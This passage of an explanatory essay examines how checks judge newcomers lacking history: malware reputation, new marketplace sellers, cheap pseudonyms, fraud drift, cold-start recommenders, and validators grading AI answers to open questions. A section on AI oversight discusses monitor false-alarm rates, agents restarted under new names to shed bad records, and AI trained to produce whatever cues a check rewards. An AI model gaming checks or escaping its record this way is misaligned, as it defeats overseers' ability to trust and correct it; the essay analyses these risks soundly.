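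Polonium's priors count rarity against a file, but in 2015 rarity hardly distinguished known malware from program files in general. About 89% of all program files reported by users of Symantec's Norton software were on a single machine, compared with 86% of known malware files, although unidentified malware may well be rarer. Among the single-machine files, harmless ones outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1.

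Most of these harmless files are unique only because Li and colleagues count two files as different if a single bit differs. Microsoft's .NET framework compiles programs separately on each computer, which often produces a slightly different file each time, and other software writes a serial number or licence key into its files. This is the reference class problem again, because a file with no exact precedent can still belong to a class with many examples, such as web page components compiled by .NET.

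Li and colleagues built a system that uses this. It predicts from the other software on a computer whether harmless one-off files are likely there. Visual Studio, a programming tool, is a strong sign that they are. The system then clears any file whose name, location and size closely match a known group of harmless one-off files, and accepts a looser match on computers where such files are likely. A classifier examines the remaining files, using evidence that includes the file's name, the technical information in its header, how random each part of the file looks, and which Windows functions it calls.

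The whole system caught 92.1% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1.4%. That result depends partly on the profile of the host computer, which is closer to reputation by association. Li and colleagues describe the approach as classification purely from static features, which can be read without running the file, but this is true only of the classifier. The classifier alone caught 83% at a false positive rate of 1%, on a test set from which the researchers had already removed the obviously harmless files. Neither figure shows how well content alone would do on all files found on only one machine.

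These rates don't directly tell an analyst how likely an alarm is to be correct. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of bad cases among everything the check examines. If there are R good cases for every bad one, then

share of alarms that are correct = TPR ÷ (TPR + R × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Both rates and R have to describe the same population, which is easy to get wrong here. While training the classifier, Li and colleagues filtered out so many harmless files that the ratio fell from 80 to 1 to 9 to 1. The 1.4% belongs to the whole system, whose input is the unfiltered files, so the correct ratio is 80:

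0.921 ÷ (0.921 + 80 × 0.014) = 0.45

Suppose a detector catches 92% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1.4% of harmless ones. Applied to all 200,000 malicious and 16 million harmless files in the data, it would produce about 184,000 correct alarms and 224,000 false ones, so about 45% of its alarms would be correct. Mistakenly using a ratio of 9 harmless files per malicious one, instead of 80, would give 88%. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.13%.

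A system like this is still useful for deciding what to examine more closely. About 1 in 81 of the files it checks is malicious, compared with nearly 1 in 2 of those it flags and 1 in 1,000 of those it clears. The results may be worse in practice, because Li and colleagues tested only on files that people could label with high confidence.

### New sellers and new products

An investigator can learn little about a file beyond its contents and location, but a new seller in an online shop may share details with existing sellers. Amazon uses such links to predict which listings will lead to customer complaints. *ColdGuess* (He, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that combines the data on a listing with data on the seller, the product, the seller's other listings and any linked sellers. The paper compares it with LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, which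 used the same data on each listing but not the links.

To simulate newcomers, He and colleagues took existing listings and blanked the fields a newcomer would lack. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the check ranks a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

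| What is new | Fields blanked | ColdGuess's average gain in AUC over LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.2 points |
| The listing | The listing's history | 1.8 points |
| The listing and the seller | Also the seller's history | 5.9 points |
| The listing, the seller and the product | Also the product's history | 17.2 points |

The averages cover eight types of complaint and a "normal" category. In the hardest condition, the gains for individual categories ranged from 9.5 to 34.1 points in one month's data.

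He and colleagues also tried a simpler way to use the links. They filled in each new seller's missing fields with the average of the linked sellers' values and gave the result to LightGBM. In the hardest condition this gained only 2.3 points, so most of ColdGuess's advantage came from learning how much weight to give different kinds of neighbours.

He and colleagues published only the differences, so it is hard to tell how well ColdGuess judges newcomers in absolute terms. A gain of 17 points could be a rise from 55% to 72%, which would still be a poor check, or from 75% to 92%. Much of the growing gap could also come from LightGBM getting worse. It apparently trained on complete data and then received zeros in fields it had learned to rely on. The same situation produced the avoidable loss in the worked example on code changes. A version of LightGBM trained with some fields blanked might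 have closed part of the gap, but He and colleagues don't report such a test.

The simulated newcomers were also established sellers with some of their data hidden. They kept their links to other sellers, which may have built up over years. A real newcomer probably has fewer links, and a banned seller who is starting again has good reason to avoid them. When links exist, ColdGuess uses the reputations of the linked sellers in place of the missing track record, so it still relies on other sellers' history.

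A more recent result on bots visiting an online shop follows the same pattern. Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, trained two models on one week of visits and tested them on the next. The model that looked at each visit separately fell from an AUC of 0.910 to 0.850. The model that also used links between visits and pages fell only from 0.971 to 0.963, and it failed mainly when both the visitor and the pages were new. Part of both drops may be the usual difference between training data and fresh data. The test may also have been too easy, since some of the bots were scripts the researchers had added to the traffic.

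### Newcomers who have been there before

Offenders can choose whether to join the group of newcomers, and their choice depends on how the check treats that group, so its quality isn't fixed, although the discussion so far has treated it that way. Suppose 1,000 honest sellers and 20 dishonest ones join a marketplace each month. Because only about 2% of newcomers are dishonest, the marketplace decides to trust them. If each dishonest seller then returns under a new name after every ban and opens ten accounts a month, the same 20 people hold 200 of 1,200 new accounts, or 17%. The average of recent newcomers therefore stops being an accurate substitute for a missing record once people respond to its use.

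Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem with game theory in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them.

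If names were permanent, players could sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who had cheated in the previous round. When players can change names freely, a cheater can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating after any offence, but then a single accident would end cooperation for good. Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Established players cheat them some of the time, and newcomers accept this until they have a good reputation.

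The dues must be just large enough to make a fresh start unattractive. Cheating a cooperator gains 1 point, and the player remains in the game next round with probability 1 − α. A player who returns as a newcomer must therefore expect to lose at least 1 ÷ (1 − α) points compared with one who kept a good name. With α = 0.1 and very few accidents, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, which makes an honest newcomer lose about 1.05 points. Established players gain half of that, and the other half, about 5% of what full cooperation would have earned, goes to no one. In general, this share is α ÷ (2 − α), so it grows with player turnover.

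Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where accidents sometimes happen, no stable arrangement does much better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Honest newcomers are treated worse even though everyone is rational and nobody is prejudiced against them, because a good name is only worth protecting if starting again would leave people worse off. Friedman and Resnick found similar customs online, where eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and newcomers who traded cards for the game Magic had to send theirs first.

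An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich offenders would keep out poor honest people. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single permanent name in each community. A trusted organisation would check that nobody got more than one, and cryptography would prevent it from learning who held which name.

Fraud detectors can also look for links that are harder to change than a name. *Graph neural networks for financial fraud detection* (Cheng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that connect accounts when they share a device or behave very similarly. Such a system can treat a new account with no history as suspicious if it was opened on a known fraudster's phone.

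Offenders can also build a good record before they misuse it. In *DFraud3*, Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues (2020) studied 2,121 Yelp users who had posted both genuine and fraudulent reviews, and found that 1,319 (62%) had started with genuine ones. A short good record is therefore weak evidence of honesty in this setting. Reading the reviews may not help much either, since Shehnepoor and colleagues note that people do little better than chance at recognising fraudulent ones.

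Some content cues are much harder to fake than others. In the study of single-machine files, Li and colleagues simulated attackers who could change up to 10% of the features a classifier used. The AUC fell to 0.78 for a classifier that used only file names and locations, and to 0.88 for one that also used header data and Windows functions. An attacker can easily rename a file, but the malware may need certain Windows functions to do its damage.

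### When the kind of fraud changes

A case can also have every field filled in and still be unlike anything the check has learned from.

In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) published data from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, on about 204,000 Bitcoin transactions. Elliptic had labelled 4,545 of them as illicit (from scams, ransomware and similar sources) and 42,019 as legitimate. The transactions fall into 49 snapshots about two weeks apart. Weber and colleagues trained several classifiers on the first 34 snapshots and tested them on the last 15.

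One of the best methods was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. It scored 0.79 on F1, which combines the share of bad cases caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision) and is high only if both are. But a dark market, a site for illegal trade, closed suddenly at snapshot 43, and every method performed poorly from then on. Weber and colleagues also retrained a random forest after each snapshot with the correct labels for everything up to that point, which is more labels than a real investigator would have. It still couldn't reliably find the new illicit transactions.

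Presumably the market had supplied many of the illicit transactions the classifiers learned from, and the remaining illicit transactions came from other sources. The later transactions had the same fields as the earlier ones, so nothing in the data would have made a check return "unknown".

The drop may have another cause. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) cites an audit of the Elliptic data which found that the same Bitcoin addresses appear in both the training and test transactions. Many of the features also summarise an address's activity, including activity from the test period. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising known addresses, without learning much about illicit behaviour. If some of the classifiers did this, their scores before the closure were too high, and they lost a useful cue when the market's addresses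 became inactive.

Liang and colleagues ran their own test on 265,352 labelled addresses from an extension of the same data, in which each address appears only once. They trained on addresses that first appeared by mid-March 2017 and tested on those that appeared from the end of March to October. They also removed later information from the features. Earlier researchers had split the addresses without regard to time, so their training and test addresses came from the same months.

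| Random forest | Addresses from the same months | Addresses from later months |
|---|---|---|
| Share of illicit addresses caught | 79% | 23% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 92% | 41% |
| F1 | 0.846 | 0.291 |

On the later addresses, the random forest did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method that scored 0.285. Almost all of the drop came from the change of period, because removing later information changed the features of only 1.45% of the training addresses.

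The test addresses were new to the classifier in both columns, so their novelty can't explain the difference. The classifier did well on new addresses when it had learned from others active in the same months. A published accuracy for "new accounts" may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on accounts that open after training ends, unless the researchers also separated the training and test accounts in time. The later months include the closure of the dark market, and Liang and colleagues don't report how much of the drop came from that event and how much from gradual change.

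### How far the comparison with AI oversight goes

Base rates matter in the same way for AI oversight. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor has the same error rates as the system for single-machine files. Fewer than 1 in 150 of its alarms would be correct, so its operator would need a quick second check or a far lower false positive rate.

Most of what an AI produces is also unique, like files found on only one machine, so a monitor has the same problem finding a reference class for it. An operator can also easily shut down an agent with a bad record and restart it under another name, and a check that trusts every new agent gives operators a reason to do this. An agent's move to a new kind of work is comparable to the closure of the dark market.

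The comparison is weaker for measuring a check's accuracy. Li and colleagues had 200,000 confirmed malicious files. People who supervise AI have far fewer confirmed cases of serious misconduct, so they often have to estimate detection rates from staged examples and can only guess at the base rate. A shop also learns about defective products from customer complaints, though these come late and cover only the listings it allowed. If an AI makes a subtle error in work that its supervisors can't fully follow, they may never find out.

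Deterrence may not carry over to AI agents either. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers accept bad treatment because they expect to benefit from a good reputation later. The company behind an AI agent has a similar interest in its reputation, but it is unclear whether the agent itself would behave better to protect a record. Tight limits on what a new agent may do would reduce the damage it can cause, whether or not they influence its behaviour.

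AI supervisors are in some respects better off than marketplaces. Amazon has to infer whether two sellers are connected, but a developer knows which agents run on the same model. If one copy of a model behaves well, that is much stronger evidence about another copy than a seller's record is about a linked seller, at least when the copies have similar tasks and instructions. A developer can also test a model on thousands of tasks before release, whereas a marketplace would struggle to test a new seller on that many orders.

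## Recommending to new users and recommending new items

Streaming services and online shops also have to judge newcomers, but they judge whether a person and an item suit each other, and usually nobody is trying to cheat. A common approach, *collaborative filtering*, predicts what a person will like from what other people chose. In its pure form it uses only history cues, so it is a clear example of what happens when those cues are missing.

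### Why a new item has no score

Many of these systems use *matrix factorisation*. Koren, Bell and Volinsky helped to make it popular during the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009), they wrote that the competition had shown it to be better than older methods that find similar users or items.

Suppose Ann gives film A 4 stars and film B 2 stars, and Bob gives film A 2 stars. Matrix factorisation assigns a number to each person and each film so that multiplying the two gives the rating. Assigning 2 to Ann, 1 to Bob, 2 to film A and 1 to film B reproduces all three ratings and predicts that Bob would give film B 1 × 1 = 1 star.

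| | Film A (2) | Film B (1) | Film C (?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (2) | 4 | 2 | No rating |
| Bob (1) | 2 | Predicted: 1 | No rating |

The software finds such numbers by minimising the squared difference between the products and the known ratings:

error = (4 − Ann × A)² + (2 − Ann × B)² + (2 − Bob × A)²

Film C came out today and nobody has rated it. Its number doesn't appear in this formula, so 5 fits the data as well as 0 or −3, and any score for film C would only reflect the number the software happened to start with.

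A single rating changes that. If Ann gives film C 3 stars, its number becomes 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, and Bob's predicted rating is also 1.5. *Collaborative filtering advantages & disadvantages*, a page from a Google course for programmers, describes how real systems do the same step, keeping the users' numbers fixed and solving for the new item's. If the item has no interactions, the page suggests averaging the numbers of items from the same category or uploader.

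Real systems give each person and item a *vector*, a list of perhaps 200 numbers. To score an item for a person, the system multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which is called the dot product. One rating is much weaker evidence about 200 numbers than about a single number.

*Metadata Embeddings for User and Item Cold-start Recommendations* (Kula, 2015) compared recommendations for known and new films, using ratings from the website MovieLens. Plain matrix factorisation had an AUC of 0.762 on known films and 0.500 on new ones, which is the same as guessing. Kula's method, LightFM, learns a vector for each descriptive feature and represents a film as the sum of its features' vectors. For *The Wizard of Oz*, these features could be "musical fantasy", "Judy Garland" and the title. LightFM scored 0.763 on known films and 0.716 on new ones, so more than four fifths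 of plain matrix factorisation's drop was avoidable.

Kula also tried to match users of a statistics forum with questions they would answer. Few users had answered any given question, and plain matrix factorisation reached only 0.541 even on known questions. LightFM with descriptive tags scored 0.675 on both known and new questions, since the known questions had so little history that lacking it made almost no difference.

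### DropoutNet

LightFM builds every vector out of descriptions. Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen (2017), in *DropoutNet*, wanted to add descriptions to an existing system without losing accuracy on known items. They start with the vectors from a finished matrix factorisation, U for a user and V for an item. One neural network, f, takes the user's vector and a description of the user, Φᵤ, and produces a new user vector. A second network, g, does the same for the item with its description, Φᵥ. Training minimises the following error, summed over pairs of users and items:

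(U · V − f(U, Φᵤ) · g(V, Φᵥ))²

The networks have to reproduce scores that can be calculated directly from U and V, which they receive as inputs. Volkovs and colleagues point out that the error is therefore "trivially minimized by setting the content weights to 0" and passing the old vectors through unchanged. This makes the error exactly zero, but the networks learn nothing from the descriptions. The check with a noiseless record in the earlier worked example had the same problem.

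DropoutNet's solution is to hide the history of randomly chosen users and items during training. For an item, this means replacing V with zeros in the input but not in the target:

(U · V − f(U, Φᵤ) · g(0, Φᵥ))²

In the film example, the network would receive film A's description and a 0 instead of its 2, and would still have to predict 4 stars from Ann and 2 from Bob. It can only do this by learning that films with descriptions like A's have a number near 2. In some training batches, Volkovs and colleagues instead replace an item's vector with the average vector of the users who chose it. This prepares the network for items that have only a few interactions.

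Volkovs and colleagues tested DropoutNet on CiteULike, a site where researchers saved scientific articles to personal libraries. The data covered 5,551 users and 16,980 articles, and the descriptions were the words in each article's title and abstract. For the test on new articles, they removed 3,396 articles from training. They measured recall@100, the share of the test articles in a user's library that appear among the system's top 100 recommendations for that user.

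| Method | Known articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation alone | 0.592 | No score possible |
| Collaborative topic regression | 0.597 | 0.589 |
| Collaborative deep learning | 0.603 | 0.573 |
| DeepMusic, which describes items by content alone | 0.371 | 0.601 |
| DropoutNet, with history hidden in half of cases | 0.593 | 0.636 |

The two columns aren't comparable because the systems chose from about 17,000 articles in the test with known articles and only 3,396 in the test with new ones. A random list of 100 would contain about 0.6% of the right articles in the first test and 2.9% in the second. This probably explains why new articles look easier to recommend than known ones, which puzzled one of the paper's reviewers.

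Volkovs and colleagues also varied how often they hid the history. Hiding it in 10% of cases improved recall on new articles by over 60% compared with never hiding it, and recall kept rising as they hid it more often. Recall on known articles fell by less than 1% until the rate reached 70%, and then dropped quickly.

Performance on familiar cases dropped much less than in the worked example, probably because a neural network can distinguish a row of 200 zeros from a real vector and weight the description differently in each case.

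Hiding inputs during training is now common well beyond recommendation. *A Survey on Dropout Methods and Experimental Verification in Recommendation* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2022) covers more than seventy methods that randomly remove something during training, including one used for BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words.

### Whether two separate models would do

NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews. One reviewer noted that recall on new articles was highest at a rate of 1, when the network never received any article's history. The reviewer asked why not simply train one model without history for new articles and a full model for known ones.

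The comparison with DeepMusic seems to show that history is an important input during training even when the aim is to handle newcomers, as Volkovs and colleagues conclude. DeepMusic works out an item's vector from content alone, and they gave it the same network size and training objective as DropoutNet. Its recall on new articles was 0.601, against DropoutNet's 0.636. The gap was much larger on a second dataset, which covered 1.5 million users and 1.3 million jobs from the career network XING. There DropoutNet's recall for new users and new jobs was over 50% higher than DeepMusic's at most list lengths.

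But DeepMusic differs slightly from the model the reviewer had in mind. At a rate of 1, DropoutNet trains without any article's history but still receives every user's history. If that version did best on CiteULike, then seeing articles' histories during training didn't help with new articles, and DropoutNet's lead over DeepMusic must have another cause. The reviewer's objection therefore holds for new articles on CiteULike. It is unresolved for jobs, because Volkovs and colleagues only report results on the XING data for a rate of 0.5.

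With a single model, nobody has to decide when an item has enough history to move from one model to another, which is one practical advantage over using two. The right time to move an item depends on how quickly its history becomes useful.

### How quickly history becomes useful again

Volkovs and colleagues took 10,000 XING users whose history they had hidden and restored their first five interactions one at a time. After each interaction, they averaged the vectors of the jobs the user had interacted with and passed the average through DropoutNet without retraining it. DropoutNet gave better recommendations than the averaged vectors alone at every step from zero to five interactions. They report similar results for new jobs.

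GroupLens, the research group behind MovieLens, also found that a few ratings can be enough, depending on the method. MovieLens used to require 15 ratings from new users before it recommended anything. In the group's *recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*, the best method needed two or three ratings on most measures to beat a list of the highest-rated films, and at least four to beat a version of the list adjusted for how generously the user rates. A method based on similar items needed at least 13 ratings to predict more accurately than the simple average.

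In *Recommending new movies*, Pilászy and Tikk (2009) found that even 10 ratings of a new film were more useful than its metadata, the descriptive information about the film, for predicting what other users would think of it.

A more recent result seems to contradict these. In *GenZ*, Jojic and Jojic (2025) calculated a 32-number vector for each film in the Netflix Prize data. They deleted one film's ratings, restored them user by user in random order, and measured the cosine similarity between the film's new vector and the original. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over 100 films, the similarity was only about 0.38 after 1,000 users and 0.57 after 4,000. They conclude that a film typically needs hundreds of ratings before its vector settles.

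These findings are compatible because the tests measured different things. DropoutNet only had to give better recommendations than a simple alternative, and it could use descriptions as well as interactions. GenZ's simulation measured when ratings alone would recover the vector that a film eventually gets from its whole audience. A film's vector may be good enough for recommendations long before it is close to the final one.

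The units also differ, because the GenZ simulation counts users rather than ratings, and many of those users never rated the film. The Netflix data contain about 100 million ratings, or roughly 1.2% of possible user-film pairs. If the 4,000 users were a random sample, they would have supplied only about 50 ratings of an average film, so "hundreds of ratings" may be too high.

### Language models and new items

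GenZ also shows how a language model can replace some of the missing history. A statistical model first sorts films into two groups according to the errors in its predictions. GPT-5 compares examples from both groups and suggests a feature that separates them, such as belonging to a franchise. Another language model then labels which films have the feature, and the process repeats. Vectors predicted from the resulting features had a similarity of about 0.59 to the real ones. The similarity was 0.48 when GPT-5 proposed features from only a description of the task and the film titles.

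The 0.59 is slightly above what 4,000 users' ratings achieved, but GenZ might not do as well with a film released today. Jojic and Jojic used the 512 most-watched films and gave the language models only titles and years, so the models relied on information from their training. Several useful features were Academy Awards or nominations. An award reflects other people's judgment after seeing the film, so it is a history cue that a new film doesn't have yet.

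The same doubt applies to other impressive results. *ItemRAG* (2025) describes a recommender that tells a language model which products people buy together. Its accuracy fell by only 1% on average for new products, but these were existing products whose purchase records the researchers had deleted. *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that, in a similar test, the language model's original training data may have included the items hidden from the recommender.

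*LLM Reasoning for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study at Netflix, avoided this by using titles released after the language model's training. The model had to pick the right title from 50 candidates. For titles the user hadn't watched before, asking it to summarise the user's interests and reason about the candidates first gave 23% more correct picks than asking for an immediate answer.

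Further training affected familiar and new titles very differently. Li and colleagues first trained a model to imitate successful reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct picks. On the same measure, this combination raised accuracy by 33% for familiar titles, enough to beat Netflix's production system, but by only 0.3% for new titles. Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy for new titles by 6%. A developer who chose between the two methods by their results on familiar titles would have picked the worse one for new titles.

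*A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten recommenders, eight of which generate the name or code of the next item. The table shows the results for three of them on data from Steam, a computer game store, as the share of cases in which the right game was among the top ten recommendations.

| Recommender | Known users and games | New users | New games |
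|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, which uses past choices only | 7.7% | 5.3% | 0.15% |
| OneRec, which generates a code for each game | 8.3% | 6.1% | 0.69% |
| TID, which generates the game's title | 4.8% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Recommending new games was far harder than recommending to new users, although the test exaggerates the difference because each "new" user still had between one and ten past choices, while the new games had none. Using titles worked best for new games, but worse than using codes for known games.

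The weakness of the codes is surprising because they are based on item descriptions, and similar items get similar codes. Zhang and colleagues traced it to how the recommender writes a code one symbol at a time, choosing only among symbols that lead to an existing item. In one system, it had 256 options for the first symbol and, on average, about 35 for the second and 1.3 for the third. Training made it favour the first symbols of known items, and once it chose the wrong first symbol, it could no longer reach the new item. Reducing the number of possible symbols from 256 to 32 doubled recall on new items from 0.34% to 0.68%, but lowered recall on known items from 6.5% to 6.0%. Larger language models helped only a little, and reinforcement learning made the results slightly worse.

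In many systems a language model doesn't search the whole catalogue. A faster program selects a few hundred candidates, which the language model then ranks. The chance that the right item ends up in the top ten is therefore

chance that it is among the candidates × chance that it is then ranked in the top ten

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation*, Dong, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured both parts on five datasets in which 32% to 91% of the items to be found were new. The best standard program for each dataset included the right item among 200 candidates only 4.6% to 22.9% of the time. When language models ranked these candidates, the right item reached the top ten in at most 1.4% of cases.

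The language models could sometimes rank new items well when those items reached them. Dong and colleagues also ran a test on news articles in which the right article was always among the candidates. The language model Qwen3-32B put it in the top ten 16.9% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best conventional method. So a check that reads content can judge new cases well and still make little difference if an earlier step based on history filters them out. Meta's code review system also filters by history first, so a runbook without a record never reaches the language model.

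Dong and colleagues then trained a program to combine ten ways of finding candidates, which raised the share of right news articles among the candidates from 4.6% to 7.5%. In Yelp data, giving new items five times the weight in training raised the share of new restaurants found by about 10 percentage points and lowered the share of known ones found by 4 to 5 points.

A language model's estimate can also serve as a starting point that real feedback gradually replaces. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, tested this at Naver Webtoon, an online comics service that promotes its series by showing readers' comments. A language model read each comment and estimated how often people would click on it, and the system treated the estimate as equivalent to 40 earlier views. After n real views, the estimate's share of the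 evidence is roughly

40 ÷ (40 + n)

This falls to a half after 40 views and a tenth after 360. To choose comments, the system draws a random click rate for each one from the range its evidence supports, and shows the ten with the highest draws. A comment with little evidence has a wide range, so it sometimes draws a high rate and is shown.

Lee and colleagues ran a live test in March and April 2026 with about 595,000 users in each group. In one group, the language model's estimates allowed for differences between male and female readers. Compared with a system that started without an estimate, click rates rose by 9.5% for comments with 10 to 49 earlier views, 6.7% for those with 50 to 199, and 3.1% for those with 200 or more. Below 10 views, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the estimates only clearly helped when there was some feedback to combine with them. The overall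 gain of 1.5% wasn't statistically significant. In another group, the estimates favoured comments that conveyed what was distinctive about a series, which lowered clicks by 5.7% overall.

### What makes recommendation easier than oversight

A bad recommendation does very little harm. A reader who ignores a dull comment loses a few seconds, so a service can show new items just to find out how people react. *ExcUseMe* (Aharon, Anava and colleagues, 2015) describes systems that set aside part of their user traffic for this. A supervisor can't let an AI agent delete a customer's database to find out whether it would, but can run similar experiments on low-stakes or simulated tasks.

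Feedback on recommendations is also fast and plentiful. Naver Webtoon updated its estimates every hour, and readers clicked on about 18 of every 1,000 comments they saw. A few ratings can show what a user likes, but ruling out a rare harm by an AI agent takes hundreds or thousands of incident-free actions. Evidence about common faults, such as code that fails its tests, builds up much faster.

Finally, most of the content a recommender uses isn't written to deceive it. Publishers exaggerate and some sellers buy fake reviews, but a scientific abstract usually describes its article accurately, and Naver Webtoon's staff had screened the comments by hand. DropoutNet can therefore safely rely on descriptions when history is missing. An AI trained to satisfy a check, however, may learn to produce whatever content cues the check rewards, which makes those cues less reliable when the check has no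 other information to use.

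## Grading AI on tasks without known answers

Naver Webtoon could tell within hours whether readers liked a comment. Someone who asks an AI to settle an open question in mathematics may wait years to find out whether the answer is right. The AI may have a long record by then, but there will be no earlier graded answers to that question.

An exam grader usually has a *reference answer*, a known correct answer to compare with the AI's output. This is a history cue, because it exists only if somebody has already solved the problem. The grader can also compare the AI's score with those of people and other models. If specialists average 70% on an exam and last year's best model got 40%, a new model's 60% is easy to interpret. On a task that nobody has attempted, 60% could be excellent or poor. The grader of a new task also lacks familiarity with the problem. A teacher who has marked the same question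 for ten years knows which wrong answers look convincing and notices when the question is badly worded.

### Five hundred unanswered questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tested language models on 500 questions that had no known answers. They took them from Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people post questions and vote on them. Starting with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites, they narrowed the pool in three steps:

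1. **Fixed rules.** A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and rank in the top tenth of its site's unanswered questions by votes. It also needed a minimum number of views and upvotes, which varied by site. This left 33,916 questions.
2. **Language models.** OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, assessed the result three times. It had to find the question clear, objective and solvable in principle every time. On average, it also had to put the chance that GPT-4o was right at 40% or less, and the chance that experts could solve the question at 70% or less. This left 7,685.
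3. **People.** Reviewers removed duplicates and questions that were trivial or off-topic, and chose the final 500.

The selection relies heavily on the questions' history, even though they have no known answers. A question can go unanswered for years because it is hard or because nobody cared about it, and the rules on views and votes are meant to exclude the neglected ones. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always work, and that some of the questions may only need a long web search. The second step also depends on o4-mini, which had to estimate whether GPT-4o's answers were right without reference answers to check them against.

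### Checks that try to rule out wrong answers

To assess the models' answers, Nie and colleagues built what they call validators, which are language models with instructions for judging an answer. The version they used on the open questions has three stages:

- **Cycle consistency.** The validator reads the answer, works out what question it would be answering, and compares that with the real one. If someone asked for a proof about all networks and the answer only covers networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, the two questions won't match.
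- **Facts and logic.** The validator looks for factual errors, faulty arithmetic and gaps in the reasoning.
- **Correctness.** The validator judges whether the answer is accurate and complete.

Each stage runs three times, and the answer must pass every time before it moves on, so a single objection among the nine judgements rejects it.

This strictness is deliberate, because Nie and colleagues want validators to rule out wrong answers and leave people to confirm the right ones. When a hard question looks easy, one model can produce a plausible wrong answer and another can approve it, and an expert then has to spend time finding the mistake. Ruling out an answer is also easier than confirming one, since a single definite error invalidates a proof, but a judge that finds no error may have missed one.

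### Tuning the validators on an exam

Nobody can measure how often a validator is right about questions without known answers. Nie and colleagues therefore tested validators on Humanity's Last Exam instead, a set of very hard questions with known answers. They removed the multiple-choice questions, drew 500 of the rest, and had five models answer 100 each. The models got only about 13% right. The validators judged the models' answers without seeing the correct ones.

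The table shows some of the results. The column on wrong answers follows from the other published figures.

| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were right | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple request | 91% | 89% | 13% | 22% |
| o3-mini, three stages | 94% | 74% | 16% | 34% |
| o3, simple request | 78% | 45% | 21% | 58% |
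| o3, three stages | 34% | 11% | 31% | 82% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 25% | 6% | 40% | 85% |

All of these models are now old, and current ones may judge much better. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked only whether an answer was correct, it accepted almost everything, so its approval carried practically no information. The best validator was far more selective, but only 40% of the answers it accepted were correct. That figure is based on just 40 accepted answers, so it is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. It is probably also a little too high, because Nie and colleagues picked the best of many designs on the same questions.

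The last column is misleading because a validator that rejected every answer would be useless but correct 87% of the time, more often than any validator in the table. The paper's main argument for using validators has the same problem. Nie and colleagues report that o3 answered only 20% of the exam questions correctly but judged about 65% of other models' answers correctly, and conclude that judging is easier than answering. That may be true, but these numbers don't show it, since rejecting every answer would have been correct about 80% of the time.

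It is more informative to ask how much an acceptance changes the odds that an answer is right:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

The ratio is about 3 for o3 with three stages (0.34 ÷ 0.11), about 4.5 for the pair of models, and 1.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple request.

Adding rounds of checking didn't reliably help. With o3, going from three rounds to five lowered the share of accepted answers that were right from 31% to 26%, because the extra rounds rejected a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Unlike most fraud detectors, these validators have no cut-off that an operator can adjust gradually.

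When used as validators with simple requests, OpenAI's models also overrated answers from other OpenAI models of the same series, Gemini overrated its own, and Claude overrated every model's. The three-stage version of o3 largely removed this bias on the exam. Nie and colleagues also found that weak validators couldn't rank the answering models correctly. Four of the five models came first under at least one of six validators. They therefore advise against using validators alone to rank models.

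### What human reviewers found

Nie and colleagues ran the three-stage o3 validator on eight models' answers to the open questions. It accepted 193 of 4,000 answers, or about 5%, covering 144 questions. OpenAI's o3-pro had the most accepted answers, with 75, while GPT-4o had none.

Experts and some of the original askers then reviewed the accepted answers. They could reach a verdict on 91 of the 144 questions and confirmed a correct answer to 10, six of them in mathematics. On a separate list of the 25 most popular questions, drawn from the same 500, the validator accepted four answers. Reviewers checked three of these and found all three wrong.

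Many of the wrong answers cited works that don't exist. The validator missed this because it ran on a model built for reasoning rather than web search. Readers trust a cited answer partly because of its source, so these citations gave the wrong answers unwarranted credibility.

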